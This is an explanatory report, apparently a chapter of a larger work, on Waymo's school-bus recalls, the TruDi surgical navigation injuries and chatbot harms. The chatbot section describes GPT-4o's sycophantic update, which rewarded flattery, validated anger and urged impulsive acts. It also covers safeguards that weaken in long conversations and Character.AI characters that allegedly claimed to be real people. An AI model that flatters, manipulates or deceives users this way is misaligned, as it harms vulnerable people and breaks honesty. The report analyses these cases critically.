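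Waymo's engineers identified the cause in October, and the company installed a correction between 5 and 17 November. Meanwhile, the Austin school district, which had been documenting violations, wrote to Waymo citing 19 of them. In one, the car passed the bus while a student was still in the road, according to NPR's *Waymo will recall software after its self-driving cars passed stopped school buses*. The district asked Waymo to keep its cars off the streets when children were travelling to and from school. On 24 November Tanya Topka, the head of NHTSA's defects office, asked the company whether it had complied and whether it would file a recall (*School Bus Follow Up Austin*, 2025). Waymo refused to suspend its service, according to Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle illegally passing an Austin school bus*.

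Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reports that the district told NHTSA of five November violations that occurred after Waymo said it had updated the software. These are weak evidence that the correction failed, because some cars did not receive it until the middle of the month. But by 12 December, Austin officials had pointed to at least three incidents that occurred after every car had the update, The Washington Times (2025) reported. Further incidents occurred on 12 January, 14 January and 25 March. The one on 14 January involved a bus on a special-needs route.

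The correction stopped the software from prioritising a clear path for other vehicles over waiting for the bus, and Waymo made other improvements to how its cars behave around school buses. These changes would not stop a car from acting on a remote worker's wrong answer. At least one later violation therefore seems to have had a different immediate cause from the one Waymo had described and corrected.

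### What a recall by remote update does

Waymo decided on 2 December to issue a recall and on 10 December filed it, covering 3,067 vehicles. By then all of them had been running the new software for more than three weeks, so the recall changed nothing in the cars. It put the defect, its cause and the remedy on the public record, so that NHTSA could hold Waymo to that remedy.

In ordinary recalls, some owners never take their cars to a garage, a problem that remote updates avoid. Waymo owns its whole fleet and could update it in 12 days without notifying anybody. But installing the remedy on every car does not show that it works, and even the evidence that it was installed is Waymo's own statement. NHTSA's initial check includes the paperwork. In its reply to a later Waymo recall, for instance, NHTSA asked the company for a missing description of the remedy.

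The regulator can learn more by investigating. For each school bus incident, NHTSA demanded video and a rendering of the path the software had planned and the movements it had predicted for other road users. That material could show whether a car drove on because of the old priority error or for a new reason. Outsiders know only about the incidents that somebody recorded. The Austin bus in the January incident had stop-arm cameras that photograph passing vehicles, providing a record that Waymo does not control. In a district without such cameras, a low count might mean only that violations went unrecorded.

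The best measure would be violations per encounter with a stopped school bus. NHTSA asked Waymo how many such encounters each car had had. By the rule of three, 3,000 encounters without a violation would show that the rate was probably below one in 1,000.

### The federal investigations

NHTSA has closed its preliminary evaluation and, on 6 November 2026, opened a recall query covering 2,895 vehicles to examine whether the remedy was adequate. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that NHTSA found most of the incidents it had identified happened after Waymo completed the update, and that it will now look for their causes. The query may lead NHTSA to demand a new or wider recall, but opening it does not mean NHTSA has found that the remedy failed.

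NHTSA has kept the total number of incidents confidential, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026), so it is hard to interpret the agency's statement that most came after the update. The period after the update is also longer than the period before it. If, out of every 100 incidents, 40 fell in the eight weeks between the first known one and the end of the rollout, and 60 in the 19 weeks from then to the end of March, the weekly rate would have dropped from 5 to about 3.2. The update would then have helped even though most incidents came later, but it would still have been an inadequate remedy because the cars are supposed to stop every time.

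Waymo says it has received no citations over school buses since March, which St-Pierre (2026) also reports in *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions*. This is encouraging, particularly for Austin, where cameras have been catching violations. But a violation leads to a citation only if someone records and pursues it, and schools close for much of the summer.

The NTSB has added the March incident to its investigation and has not yet determined a probable cause. Koopman estimated in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents* that the final report was likely to take 12 to 24 months. The NTSB intends to issue safety recommendations, which could address remote assistance as well as software. Both agencies are investigating the Santa Monica crash separately.

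### Later recalls

Waymo has since recalled its software over two other hazards. On 20 April 2026, an empty car on a road with a 40 mph limit detected water that might be too deep to cross, slowed down and kept going. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), which covers 3,791 vehicles, offered no final remedy. On the day of the incident, Waymo had instead restricted where and in what weather its cars could drive. Such restrictions don't fix the software, but they can keep cars away from flooded roads if Waymo can predict where flooding will occur.

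The other recall covers 3,871 vehicles and concerns motorway construction zones. Six times in April, cars in Phoenix drove past signs closing the entry ramps. Waymo restricted motorway driving until it had made changes, but on 18 May seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes where work was under way. According to Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), the software either failed to recognise the zones or gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards. Waymo restricted motorway driving again, began updating the cars in June and resumed it on 25 June. The changes also let remote workers do more to help a car that enters such a zone, so the quality of their answers matters more.

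In the school bus and flood recalls, Waymo's software detected the hazard but responded wrongly, so better sensors would have done little to prevent either failure. Tesla's cameras, by contrast, can lose sight of a vehicle in fog or glare.

### How often Waymo's cars crash

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers, compared Waymo's cars with human drivers in a study released in July 2026. Raw crash reports make driverless cars look worse than they are because the cars' operators had to report even a scraped undercarriage, while human drivers leave about half of all crashes unreported. According to Waymo, 41% of its reported collisions changed the speed of the vehicles involved by less than 1 mph.

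To make the two sets of crashes comparable, IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) started with the reports that Waymo and other companies filed with NHTSA from 2021 to 2024. It excluded duplicates, crashes off public roads, crashes with the automation switched off and events that were not really crashes, which left 736. The researchers then judged from the damage, injuries and type of impact whether a reasonable person would have called the police, and found that only 22% of the crashes met this standard. An airbag deployment counted, for example, but a complaint of pain from somebody who then left the scene did not.

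Of these, 64 involved a Waymo driving without a human on about 50 million miles of road:

64 ÷ 50 million miles ≈ 1.3 crashes per million miles

IIHS found Waymo's crash rate to be 68% below the human rate in the same places and period. This implies that people would have about 4 crashes per million miles, or 200 over the distance Waymo drove. Random variation in Waymo's count of 64 is about 16 either way at 95% confidence, so chance alone is very unlikely to explain the gap. The researchers' judgement about which crashes were reportable is a bigger source of uncertainty, since it excluded nearly four crashes in five. But even if they had wrongly excluded as many Waymo crashes as they kept, Waymo's rate would be about 2.6 per million miles, still 36% below the human rate.

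Waymo publishes newer figures for a much greater distance, 271.3 million driverless miles to the end of June 2026. It reports 0.67 crashes with an injury per million miles, compared with 3.77 for human drivers, and 95% fewer crashes with a serious injury or death. The 95% figure is based on about three such crashes, compared with the 58 expected at the human rate.

| City | IIHS: police-reportable crashes, 2021–2024 | Waymo: crashes with any injury, to June 2026 |
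|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 76% fewer | 71% fewer |
| San Francisco | 35% fewer | 90% fewer |
| Los Angeles | 71% fewer | 65% fewer |
| Austin | 4% more | 84% fewer |
| All cities | 68% fewer | 82% fewer (including Atlanta) |

Waymo has an interest in the result, and it chose the outcomes and human benchmarks. But it bases the figures on its public reports to NHTSA and lists which reports it counted, so others can repeat the analysis. Waymo raised the human injury rate to allow for the 32% of injury crashes that people do not report to the police. Without that correction, the human rate would be about 2.6 per million miles, and Waymo's advantage would shrink from 82% to about 74%.

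The San Francisco figures differ more than that correction can explain. The studies count different crashes, and Waymo weights each city's human crash rate towards the districts where its own cars drive most, which raises the benchmark if those districts are more dangerous. Waymo began limited operation in Austin in 2024, so IIHS had few miles to analyse. The IIHS finding of 4% more crashes there is too uncertain to suggest that Waymo drives worse than people do.

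### School buses and the average crash rate

Waymo's crash rate does not include cases in which its cars illegally pass a stopped school bus without hitting anyone. The IIHS data also end before the August 2025 release that introduced the problem. Even a current crash rate would mostly reflect ordinary driving, so it would be a poor measure of safety in the rare situations when children may be crossing the road.

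Human drivers also pass stopped school buses, as Waymo reasonably points out, and all the other vehicles that passed the bus on East Oltorf Street were ordinary passenger vehicles. Waymo's safety board considered how often human drivers do this before it decided on the recall, and the company said in December 2025 that it believed its updated cars did better than people in this situation. That may be true, but testing it would require the number of violations per encounter for both groups. Even a better record than human drivers would not justify leaving a known defect in place, because Waymo can teach its cars to wait for a bus without making them less safe elsewhere.

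The violations also do not show that the fleet is more dangerous than human drivers. Austin's schools documented 19 violations and Atlanta's recorded six. If one in every hundred such violations injured a child, these 25 would cause an average of 0.25 injuries. Waymo estimates that its cars have had 841 fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had over the same distance. Even a tenth of that reduction would exceed the injuries expected from the violations.

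The Austin district asked for the service to be suspended at school times, but a citywide pause could cause more injuries than it prevented if passengers switched to human drivers who crash about three times as often as Waymo's cars. A pause limited to streets with school bus stops would carry less of this risk. The case for it was strongest in the winter, when violations were continuing and Waymo could not yet show that its fix had worked.

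### The missing mileage of other companies

The IIHS study gives a crash rate only for Waymo because no other company discloses its driverless mileage, and the federal crash-reporting order does not require companies to do so. IIHS counted 50 police-reportable crashes involving Cruise cars, ten involving Zoox cars and ten involving other companies' cars, but could not calculate rates for those companies. Ten crashes in 2 million miles would be a rate of 5 per million, which is worse than the human average of about 4. If the cars had driven 10 million miles, the rate would be 1 per million, which is better than Waymo's.

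Companies would need to report supervised and driverless miles separately, because combining them could make a company's cars look safer than they are without a driver. Of Waymo's 89 police-reportable crashes, 25 occurred under supervision, and IIHS could exclude them only because Waymo had separated its supervised miles from its driverless ones.

Waymo's results therefore cannot represent driverless cars in general, especially as a company with a poor crash rate has little reason to publish its mileage voluntarily. IIHS concluded that the present reporting system is not good enough to monitor a large expansion continuously. Claims Journal reports that Waymo plans to increase its fleet fivefold, to 20,000 vehicles. Waymo could also stop publishing its mileage at any time.

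## AI in medical devices: the TruDi surgical navigation system and the FDA's records

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices in the United States, collects reports of injuries and malfunctions but not the number of times doctors use each device. Failure rates are therefore hard to calculate, as they are for most driverless cars. The missing usage figures matter for TruDi, a system that shows surgeons where their instruments are inside a patient's head. Reports of problems with TruDi became far more frequent after it gained machine-learning features in 2021, and two patients who had strokes have sued.

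### How TruDi locates an instrument

Surgeons can treat chronic sinusitis, a lasting inflammation of the sinuses, by widening the openings that drain them. They work through the nostrils with a thin camera called an endoscope, close to the eyes, the brain and the carotid arteries, which carry blood to the brain. In the sphenoid sinus, deep behind the nose, the bone between an instrument and the carotid artery can be less than a millimetre thick.

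TruDi shows the tip of the surgeon's instrument as an icon on a scan of the patient's head made before the operation. An emitter pad generates a magnetic field, which induces a current in a sensor at the tip, and the software calculates the tip's position from that current ten times a second. The surgeon moves a probe over the patient's face to align the head with the scan, and a tracker fixed to the forehead corrects for movement.

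Clearance documents from the FDA's files, republished by Innolitics, list an accuracy of within 2 mm and an average error of 1.1 mm in simulated operations. An error of that size is within specification but can exceed the thickness of the bone beside the artery, so surgeons must keep checking the icon against what they see through the endoscope.

None of this requires machine learning. Acclarent (2021), then part of Johnson & Johnson, announced two additions to TruDi that September. TruSeg labels structures such as the eyes and brain on the scan, so that TruDi can alert the surgeon when an instrument comes near one. TruPath draws the shortest route between two points that doesn't cross bone.

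By this description, the machine learning interprets the scan, and magnetic tracking still locates the instrument. A wrong label could prevent an alert or lead to a bad route, but it would not by itself move the icon. The icon could be in the wrong place because of a badly calibrated instrument, poor alignment with the scan or an ordinary programming error, including one that engineers made while adding the AI features.

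### The injury reports and the lawsuits

According to Reuters' *As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries* (2026), the FDA received eight reports about TruDi in roughly the three years before the launch of its AI, seven of malfunctions and one of an injury. After the launch it received at least 100. All the reports are unconfirmed. The later ones describe at least ten people injured between late 2021 and November 2025, mostly in operations where TruDi allegedly gave the surgeon the wrong position for an instrument. Cerebrospinal fluid, which surrounds the brain, leaked from one patient's nose. In another case the surgeon pierced the base of the skull, and two patients had strokes after damage to a major artery.

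Integra LifeSciences, which bought Acclarent and TruDi in 2024, told Reuters that the reports "do nothing more than indicate that a TruDi system was in use" when something went wrong. It said there was no credible evidence of a causal connection between TruDi or its AI and any injury. Integra is right that these reports cannot establish a cause, but someone who reports that TruDi displayed the wrong position is alleging a malfunction, not just noting that the system was in use.

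Erin Ralph had a stroke after an operation in Fort Worth, Texas, in June 2022, and Donna Fernihough had one on the day of her operation in May 2023. In both operations the surgeon used a small balloon to widen a sinus opening, and a carotid artery was allegedly damaged. Ralph alleges that TruDi "misled and misdirected" the surgeon. Fernihough alleges that Acclarent's president wanted AI "as a marketing tool" and that the company went ahead despite the surgeon's warning of unresolved problems. She also alleges that the company aimed for only 80% accuracy in some of the technology.

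Reuters could not verify these claims, partly because a court order protects the supporting material. The 80% figure is also hard to interpret without knowing what it measured. It could mean that the model misidentified one structure in five, which would be alarming near an artery. It could also be the overlap between the model's outline of a structure and an expert's, in which case much of the disagreement might be harmless differences along the edges.

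Acclarent denies the allegations in both suits and says that it only distributed TruDi. The clearance documents support that claim by naming Biosense Webster, another Johnson & Johnson company, as the manufacturer. This could affect who pays, because Texas law generally protects sellers from liability for defects in products they did not make, but it does not affect whether TruDi was defective.

The same surgeon performed both operations and had received more than $550,000 in consulting fees from Acclarent by 2024. Ralph's lawyers initially considered whether her injury was caused by negligence, either by the surgeon or by the specialist monitoring her nerves, or by a defect in the device. They asked to question Acclarent under oath before deciding whether to sue it. They wanted to know, among other things, who had checked that the software was not "making predictive guesses about the anatomy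 of the sinuses".

A trial judge agreed, but an appeals court reversed the order on 7 June 2024, two weeks before Ralph's deadline for suing. Justice Walker (2024), in *In Re Acclarent, Inc. v. the State of Texas*, wrote that Ralph had not shown why the benefit of questioning the company so early outweighed the burden. The court ruled on procedure, not on whether TruDi was safe. The reversal meant Ralph had to decide whether to sue while knowing little about how the AI worked.

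Both suits were continuing in February 2026, and no court had yet decided whether TruDi's AI contributed to either stroke. That month, Mealey's reported in *Parties In AI Surgery Error Suit Should Cure Discovery Dispute, Judge Warns* (2026) that a federal judge in Fort Worth had asked the two sides in a case, apparently Fernihough's, to resolve a dispute over evidence themselves.

### Position errors with other causes

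TruDi had problems displaying instruments correctly before it had any AI. In March 2019 Acclarent recalled 14 suction instruments because poor calibration made the system show the wrong orientation for their tips, according to RegDataLab's *Z-0824-2020 Class II Terminated* (2020).

A much larger recall, of 1,543 wrongly calibrated suction instruments, began on 12 November 2021, six weeks after the AI launch. RegDataLab's *Z-0415-2022 Class II Ongoing* (2021) lists damage to the carotid artery among the possible results if the surgeon failed to notice the error. The lot numbers look like dates from March 2019 to July 2021. If they are, Acclarent's suppliers made all the affected instruments before the AI launch, but some resulting injuries could still appear in the count for the period after it. Integra recalled another 265 instruments in July 2024 for the same kind of error (RegDataLab's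 *Z-2507-2024 Class II Ongoing* (2024)).

Software caused at least one position error. In September 2023 Acclarent warned hospitals that version 2.3.1 of TruDi's software displayed the tip of a particular curette, a scraping instrument, in the wrong place. It told them to stop using the curette with TruDi until they had installed version 2.3.2. The FDA's *Class 2 Device Recall TruDi Navigation System* (2023) gives the cause as "Software Design Change" and the number of units as 141.

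This is the best public evidence that a change to TruDi's software made it less accurate, but the FDA's record does not mention AI, and a problem with one curette probably does not explain strokes after two balloon procedures. The difference between an AI fault and a calibration fault would matter to an engineer, because retraining the model would not fix a miscalibrated suction tube.

### Comparing the reports before and after the AI launch

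Surgeons first operated with TruDi in April 2018, Hearing Review reported. Taking that as the start, the end of September 2021 as the date of the AI launch, and November 2025 as the end of the count gives these crude rates:

| Period | Length | Reports | Reports per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the AI launch | 3.5 years | 8 | 2.3 |
| After the AI launch | 4.2 years | At least 100 | At least 24 |

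The yearly rate of reports rose about tenfold, which chance explains poorly. If the eight early reports were independent events, the underlying rate was probably no higher than 4.6 a year, at 95% confidence, and the later rate is five times that.

The risk to a patient depends on the rate of reports per operation, but the number of operations is unknown. If surgeons used TruDi 1,000 times a year before the AI launch and 10,000 times a year after it, the rate barely changed, from 2.3 to 2.4 reports per 1,000 operations. If use only doubled, to 2,000 operations a year, the rate rose from 2.3 to 12.

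The mix of operations may also have changed. In January 2020 the FDA cleared a version of TruDi for surgery at the base of the skull; the earlier system was cleared only for sinus procedures. Hospitals also postponed many non-urgent operations during the pandemic that began soon afterwards. Both changes would tend to make the first period look safer than the second, even if the software had stayed the same.

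Changes in reporting add to the uncertainty. The FDA sometimes receives several reports of one incident, such as one from the hospital and another from the manufacturer. If each incident produced one report before the launch and two after it, the real increase in incidents would be fivefold. Publicity also prompts people to report. Acclarent's 2023 recall letter asked hospitals to pass on any problems, and a lawsuit can lead other surgeons to reconsider an old complication. However, many incidents never reach the FDA.

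Finally, a report does not have to identify the AI as the source of the problem, and the person writing it often cannot do so. A surgeon who sees the icon in the wrong place cannot tell from the screen which component caused the error.

A tenfold rise justifies an investigation, but it cannot show that the AI caused the injuries. Comparing problems per operation in the same years at hospitals with and without the AI package would provide stronger evidence. Engineers could also replay recorded operations with the AI features switched off. That may be difficult for the two stroke cases because, according to Innolitics, version 2 of TruDi did not support archiving patient data, and the FDA did not clear version 3, which does, until July 2023.

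### Reports about other AI devices

The FDA lists 1,357 authorised devices that use AI, but describes the list as incomplete. Reuters found that at least 1,401 reports filed between 2021 and October 2025 were about listed devices. Of these, at least 115, or about 8%, mention software, algorithms or programming.

AI may have caused more or less than 8% of the problems. Some of the 115 may concern ordinary software, such as a screen that froze, and some of the other 1,286 may describe an AI error without using any of those words, because the user saw only a wrong measurement.

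A report does not establish that a device failed. In one from June 2025, someone complained that Sonio Detect, which analyses ultrasound images of fetuses, "wrongly labels fetal structures". The report did not mention harm to any patient, and the owner, Samsung Medison, said the report did not indicate a safety issue. At least 16 other reports concerned Medtronic heart monitors that had allegedly missed abnormal rhythms or pauses. Medtronic reviewed all 16 and concluded that its device had missed only one event and that some of the other reports were due to how data was displayed, but it declined to explain fully what had happened in each case.

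Medtronic says its AI greatly reduced false alerts while keeping true ones, but also warns that it can misclassify real abnormalities. Complaints are a biased measure of how well such a device works, because clinicians annoyed by false alerts can report them, while a missed abnormality may go unnoticed.

Epic's sepsis model, which performed poorly outside the hospitals where it was developed, is the clearest historical case of errors that doctors have little reason to report. In 2021 Wong and colleagues published a test of it on 38,455 stays at Michigan Medicine, a university hospital. Patients developed sepsis in 2,552 of those stays, and the model gave no alert in 1,709 of them (67%). The alert threshold used in the test produced alerts in 18% of all stays. When a patient develops sepsis without an alert, the doctor sees an illness getting worse and has little reason to suspect the software.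 The researchers could count the misses only because they compared the model's scores with what happened to every patient.

Epic released a revised model in 2022. The new version used a different definition of sepsis and depended less on whether doctors had already ordered antibiotics. Epic also recommended that hospitals train the model on their own patients' data before using it. Training on local data reduces distribution shift, but it gives each hospital a somewhat different model, so a good result at one hospital is weaker evidence that the model will work at another.

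### What recalls add

A recall is firmer evidence than an injury report because a company has acknowledged that something needs correcting. As MedTech Dive reports, *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (2025), a study in *JAMA Health Forum*, examined the recall records of 950 AI devices that the FDA had authorised by November 2024. It found 182 recalls involving 60 of the devices, or about 6%. The most common causes were diagnostic or measurement errors, followed by delay or loss of function.

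The researchers distinguished between recall events that arose from one issue, the recall numbers that the FDA issued for them, and each pairing of a recall number with a device. On the broadest count, one defect in software that several products share can produce several recalls, so the ratio of 182 to 60 does not mean that each recalled device had three separate defects.

About 43% of the recalls began within a year of authorisation, which Reuters reported was about twice the rate for all devices authorised under similar rules. Early recalls suggest that testing before sale missed problems that soon appeared in ordinary use.

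The 43% may exaggerate this because many of the devices were new. Suppose half of 100 devices had been on the market for one year and half for two, and companies recalled 4% of the remaining devices each year. There would be four recalls in the devices' first year on the market and about two in their second. About two-thirds of recalls would come in the first year, even though the risk never changed. If all 100 devices had been on the market for two years, the share would be 51%.

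The number of authorised AI devices has doubled since 2022, so this effect could also explain part of the difference from other devices. The researchers also drew a survival curve, which avoids the problem by counting each device only for the time it has been on the market.

The researchers, led by Tinglong Dai of Johns Hopkins, also found that devices without clinical validation were more likely to be recalled. Radiology Business' *AI-enabled devices lacking validation data prior to FDA clearance* describes the difference as one of prospective validation, meaning tests on patients whose results are not yet known. Dai told MedTech Dive that the "vast majority" of recalled devices had not undergone clinical trials. This alone proves little, since most AI devices that were never recalled have not undergone them either.

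The comparison between validated and unvalidated devices is more informative, but other differences between the devices may also affect how often they are recalled. TechTarget notes that most of the recalls involved publicly traded companies. These companies may sell more units, which gives users more chances to find a defect, and may have more staff to handle recalls. Investors may also put more pressure on them to launch early. The study cannot show how many recalls a trial would have prevented.

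### Clearance by similarity

Most AI devices reach the American market through 510(k) clearance, which requires the maker to show that a device is "substantially equivalent" to one legally on sale, called the predicate. The two must have the same intended use, and any technical differences must not raise new questions about safety or effectiveness. This route does not require prospective tests on people, as the American Hospital Association's *Keep an Eye on Clinical Validation Gaps in AI-Enabled Medical Devices* points out. Because the predicate has already been accepted, the maker can often use laboratory tests to show that the new device performs about as well.

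For version 2 of TruDi, Biosense Webster compared the system with Acclarent's earlier one and with Fiagon, a competitor's system. It measured positions against those of a robot, simulated operations and tested the system on cadavers. For version 3, the company used version 2 as the predicate, submitted no clinical data and received clearance in four weeks.

The average error in simulated operations was 0.63 mm for Acclarent's earlier system, 1.1 mm for version 2 and 1.2 mm for version 3. All three are lower than Fiagon's 1.79 mm and well within the 2 mm limit. The tests may have differed, but when each version has to resemble only the one before it, acceptable differences can add up.

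Skipping a clinical trial is reasonable for magnetic tracking. A robot can hold a sensor at many known positions to test whether the software calculates them correctly, and operating on patients would add little information about this. A trial would also delay useful improvements.

The argument is weaker for a model that labels anatomy, because its accuracy depends on how much patients' heads differ. It may do well on typical scans and badly on a patient whose earlier surgery removed the usual landmarks. Developers can test for this on archived scans that experts have labelled, without putting anyone at risk. The public summary for version 3 lists manual label editing among its "software enhancements" but gives no figure for the model's labelling accuracy. Biosense Webster tested all the software's functions, and these tests may have covered labelling.

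It is also unclear which clearance applied to the AI features in 2021. The FDA's recall record lists the software in use in 2023 under the January 2020 clearance, 20 months before the AI launch. Manufacturers may change a cleared device without a new application if the change could not significantly affect safety or effectiveness, and they make the initial judgement themselves. During Ralph's case, Acclarent's lawyer offered a sworn statement on whether the FDA had approved the addition of AI.

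Alexander Everhart, a specialist in device regulation at Washington University, told Reuters that makers of AI devices often cite predicate devices with no AI. He considers the FDA's traditional approach "not up to the task" of ensuring that AI devices are safe and effective.

### Updating a model after clearance

Ordinarily, a significant change to a cleared device requires a new application. Makers of AI devices may want to retrain a model every few months, as they gather data or notice that it performs badly on some patients. A predetermined change control plan lets them do this without applying each time. In the plan, the maker describes the changes it intends to make, how it will develop and test them, and what risks they could create. If the FDA authorises the plan along with the device, the maker can release any update that the plan covers and that passes the agreed tests.

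Congress gave the FDA explicit authority to approve these plans in 2022, and the agency finalised its guidance on their use in AI devices in December 2024. In February 2026 it authorised one for Carto 3, a heart-mapping system from Biosense Webster (FDA, 2026).

Such a plan can get a correction to patients sooner, and it commits the maker to a test before anyone knows the result. But the FDA does not review each update before release, so a weakness in the agreed test could let through several bad versions. For a model like TruSeg, a plan that required only good average accuracy might permit an update that labelled eyes better but arteries worse. Requiring a minimum accuracy for each structure would prevent that.

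The FDA has since revised related guidance, which is not legally binding. A draft from January 2025 asks makers of AI devices to describe their training and test data, report performance for different patient groups, and plan how to monitor the device after it is sold. In August 2025 the FDA reissued its guidance on change plans. In January 2026 it relaxed its policy on software that advises clinicians, and said it would not enforce device requirements for some programs that offer a single recommendation, provided the clinician can review the reasons for it. This safeguard depends on clinicians noticing wrong advice, and experiments suggest they often fail to do so.

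Reviewers need expertise to judge a change plan, because they must anticipate how a future model could fail. The FDA's main group of AI scientists for imaging devices had grown to about 40 people by early 2025. They tried to "break" models by testing them in varied clinical situations, and checked whether performance declined over time. About 15 of them then left or lost their jobs in government staff cuts, current and former employees told Reuters. A unit that wrote policy on digital devices lost about a third of its roughly 30 staff. Two former employees said some reviewers' workloads had nearly doubled. The health department replied that the FDA applies the same rigorous standards to AI devices as to any other product and is still recruiting specialists.

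## Chatbots and AI toys as defective products

The FDA has to clear a surgical navigation system before hospitals can buy it, but no American agency has to approve a general-purpose chatbot before its release. The developer chooses the tests and decides whether the results are good enough. In 2025 OpenAI explained in unusual detail how it had made one of these decisions badly.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

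On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model then used in its chatbot ChatGPT. The updated model was sycophantic, or overly agreeable. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it flattered people and also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

The problem came from reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which the model answers prompts, reward signals score the answers, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Different signals reward accuracy, safety or popularity with users, and their weights shape how the model behaves. The update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. Users sometimes prefer an agreeable answer to a candid one, and OpenAI believes that the new signal and other changes weakened the primary signal, which had been limiting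 sycophancy.

OpenAI did not give the weights, but invented numbers can illustrate the effect. Suppose a candid answer scores 0.8 on the primary signal and 0.4 on user feedback, while a flattering answer scores 0.6 and 0.9. If the primary signal makes up 90% of the total and user feedback the rest, the candid answer has the higher total, 0.76 to 0.63. If the primary signal's share falls to 60%, the flattering answer has the higher total, 0.72 to 0.64.

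The update also changed how the model used its memory of past conversations and added newer data. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately. The company called its explanation an early assessment. Retraining the model without the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings would better test how much they contributed.

OpenAI's tests before the launch had gone well, and users in a small trial seemed to like the new version. But the trial's measures included the same thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback that OpenAI had added to the training, so a model that had learned to please users would do well on it. OpenAI's safety tests mostly covered harm that a malicious user might do, and none of the tests required for a launch measured sycophancy. Some expert testers reported that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway because of the good results from users,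 and later described this as "the wrong call".

By Sunday 27 April OpenAI could see that something was wrong. That night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that ChatGPT receives with every conversation, and on Monday it began restoring the earlier model, which took about a day. In its first statement on the problem, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback. It has since promised to test for sycophancy and to block a launch over bad behaviour even when the figures look good.

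### Safeguards in long conversations

OpenAI trains ChatGPT to direct people who mention suicide to a crisis line, but the company acknowledged in August 2025 that this works best in short exchanges. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) explains that parts of the safety training may degrade as a conversation grows. ChatGPT might correctly suggest a hotline at first, but many messages later give an answer that its safeguards should have prevented.

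OpenAI did not explain why this happens. Distribution shift is one plausible reason, since a model trained mostly on short exchanges has had few examples of refusals after hundreds of friendly messages. The model also bases each reply on the conversation so far, including its own earlier replies, so a tone that developed over weeks can carry into the next one.

Long conversations would be riskier even if the safeguards never weakened, because each reply is another chance to fail. If one reply in 1,000 is unsafe, the chance of at least one unsafe reply is 1% in a conversation with ten replies and 63% in a conversation with 1,000. To show that safeguards weaken, testers would have to compare the failure rate per reply early and late in conversations.

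OpenAI published newer measurements in October 2025, after updating GPT-5, the successor to GPT-4o. The Decoder reported that the share of acceptable responses rose from 77% to 91% in suicide-related tests and from 50% to 97% in tests of emotional dependency. Outside experts who reviewed more than 1,800 answers found 39% to 52% fewer problematic ones from GPT-5 than from GPT-4o. OpenAI also put the model's reliability in longer, more difficult conversations at over 95%.

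The meaning of that last figure depends on what OpenAI counted. If 95% of conversations went well, one in 20 failed. If 95% of individual replies were acceptable, a conversation with 20 replies would have a 64% chance of containing at least one bad reply. The tests used difficult cases, so failures should be rarer in everyday use, but OpenAI also set the standard for its own test.

In May 2026 OpenAI announced another update, which helps ChatGPT notice risks that emerge gradually (*Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations*, 2026). A filter that checks one message at a time would miss many of these risks. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* gives the example of a conversation that makes a child emotionally dependent over several weeks, although no single reply breaks a rule.

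### Garcia v. Character Technologies

Character.AI is an app for talking to chatbots that play characters, including celebrities, fictional people and therapists. Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, began using it in April 2023 and died by suicide in February 2024. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company, its two founders and Google, which had licensed the company's technology and rehired the founders.

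*Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a ruling by the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida, sets out Garcia's allegations, which the judge had to treat as true at that stage. Sewell became attached to a character based on a television series, and wrote in his journal that he could not go a day without it. He withdrew from his family and left his basketball team. Garcia alleged that the app did not check users' ages, gave them no way to report problems or exclude indecent content, and used characters with human mannerisms, many of which insisted they were real people. Garcia (2025) later told the US Senate that the product's memory "captures a psychiatric profile of our kids".

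The defendants argued that the chatbot's output was speech protected by the First Amendment to the US Constitution, and that the app was a service, not a product. They also said they had no duty to prevent the death because they never had custody of Sewell. Google added that it had neither made nor distributed the app.

In May 2025 the judge allowed most of the case to continue. She dismissed only the claim of intentional infliction of emotional distress, according to Law360's *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide*. On the question of duty, she accepted that releasing the app could create a foreseeable risk that the company was in a position to control.

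In January 2026 Google and Character.AI agreed to settle the case, along with suits in Colorado, New York and Texas, according to AFP's *Google, Character.AI agree to settle suits involving teen suicide* (2026). JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026) reports that the court then dismissed the case and gave the parties 90 days to complete the settlement or reopen the case. The case therefore never reached a jury, and no court decided whether the app was defective or whether it contributed to Sewell's death.

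### Raine v. OpenAI

Matt and Maria Raine sued OpenAI in California in August 2025. Their 16-year-old son, Adam, had died by suicide that April after extensive conversations with ChatGPT, as Edwards reported in *After teen suicide, OpenAI claims it is “helping people when they need it most”* (2025). The parents' claims include defective design, failure to warn, negligence and wrongful death. They allege that OpenAI rushed GPT-4o to market and designed it to encourage emotional dependence. They also allege that the company's monitoring software flagged 377 of Adam's messages for self-harm, but that nothing ended the conversations. They later alleged that, before Adam's death, OpenAI had loosened its rules on discussing suicide.

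OpenAI denied in November 2025 that ChatGPT caused Adam's death. It argued that he had been at risk for years before he used ChatGPT, that the chatbot had directed him more than 100 times to seek help, and that he had broken OpenAI's terms of use, partly by getting around its safeguards. No court had ruled on the claims by then.

Both sides can cite the same conversations. A hundred referrals to a crisis line show that the safeguard often worked, but they also suggest that the software had plenty of evidence of danger. The argument about terms of use is weaker, because OpenAI could foresee that teenagers in distress would use ChatGPT and would not always follow its rules, and a safeguard for people in crisis has to work even when they are less careful than usual.

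### What caused the harm

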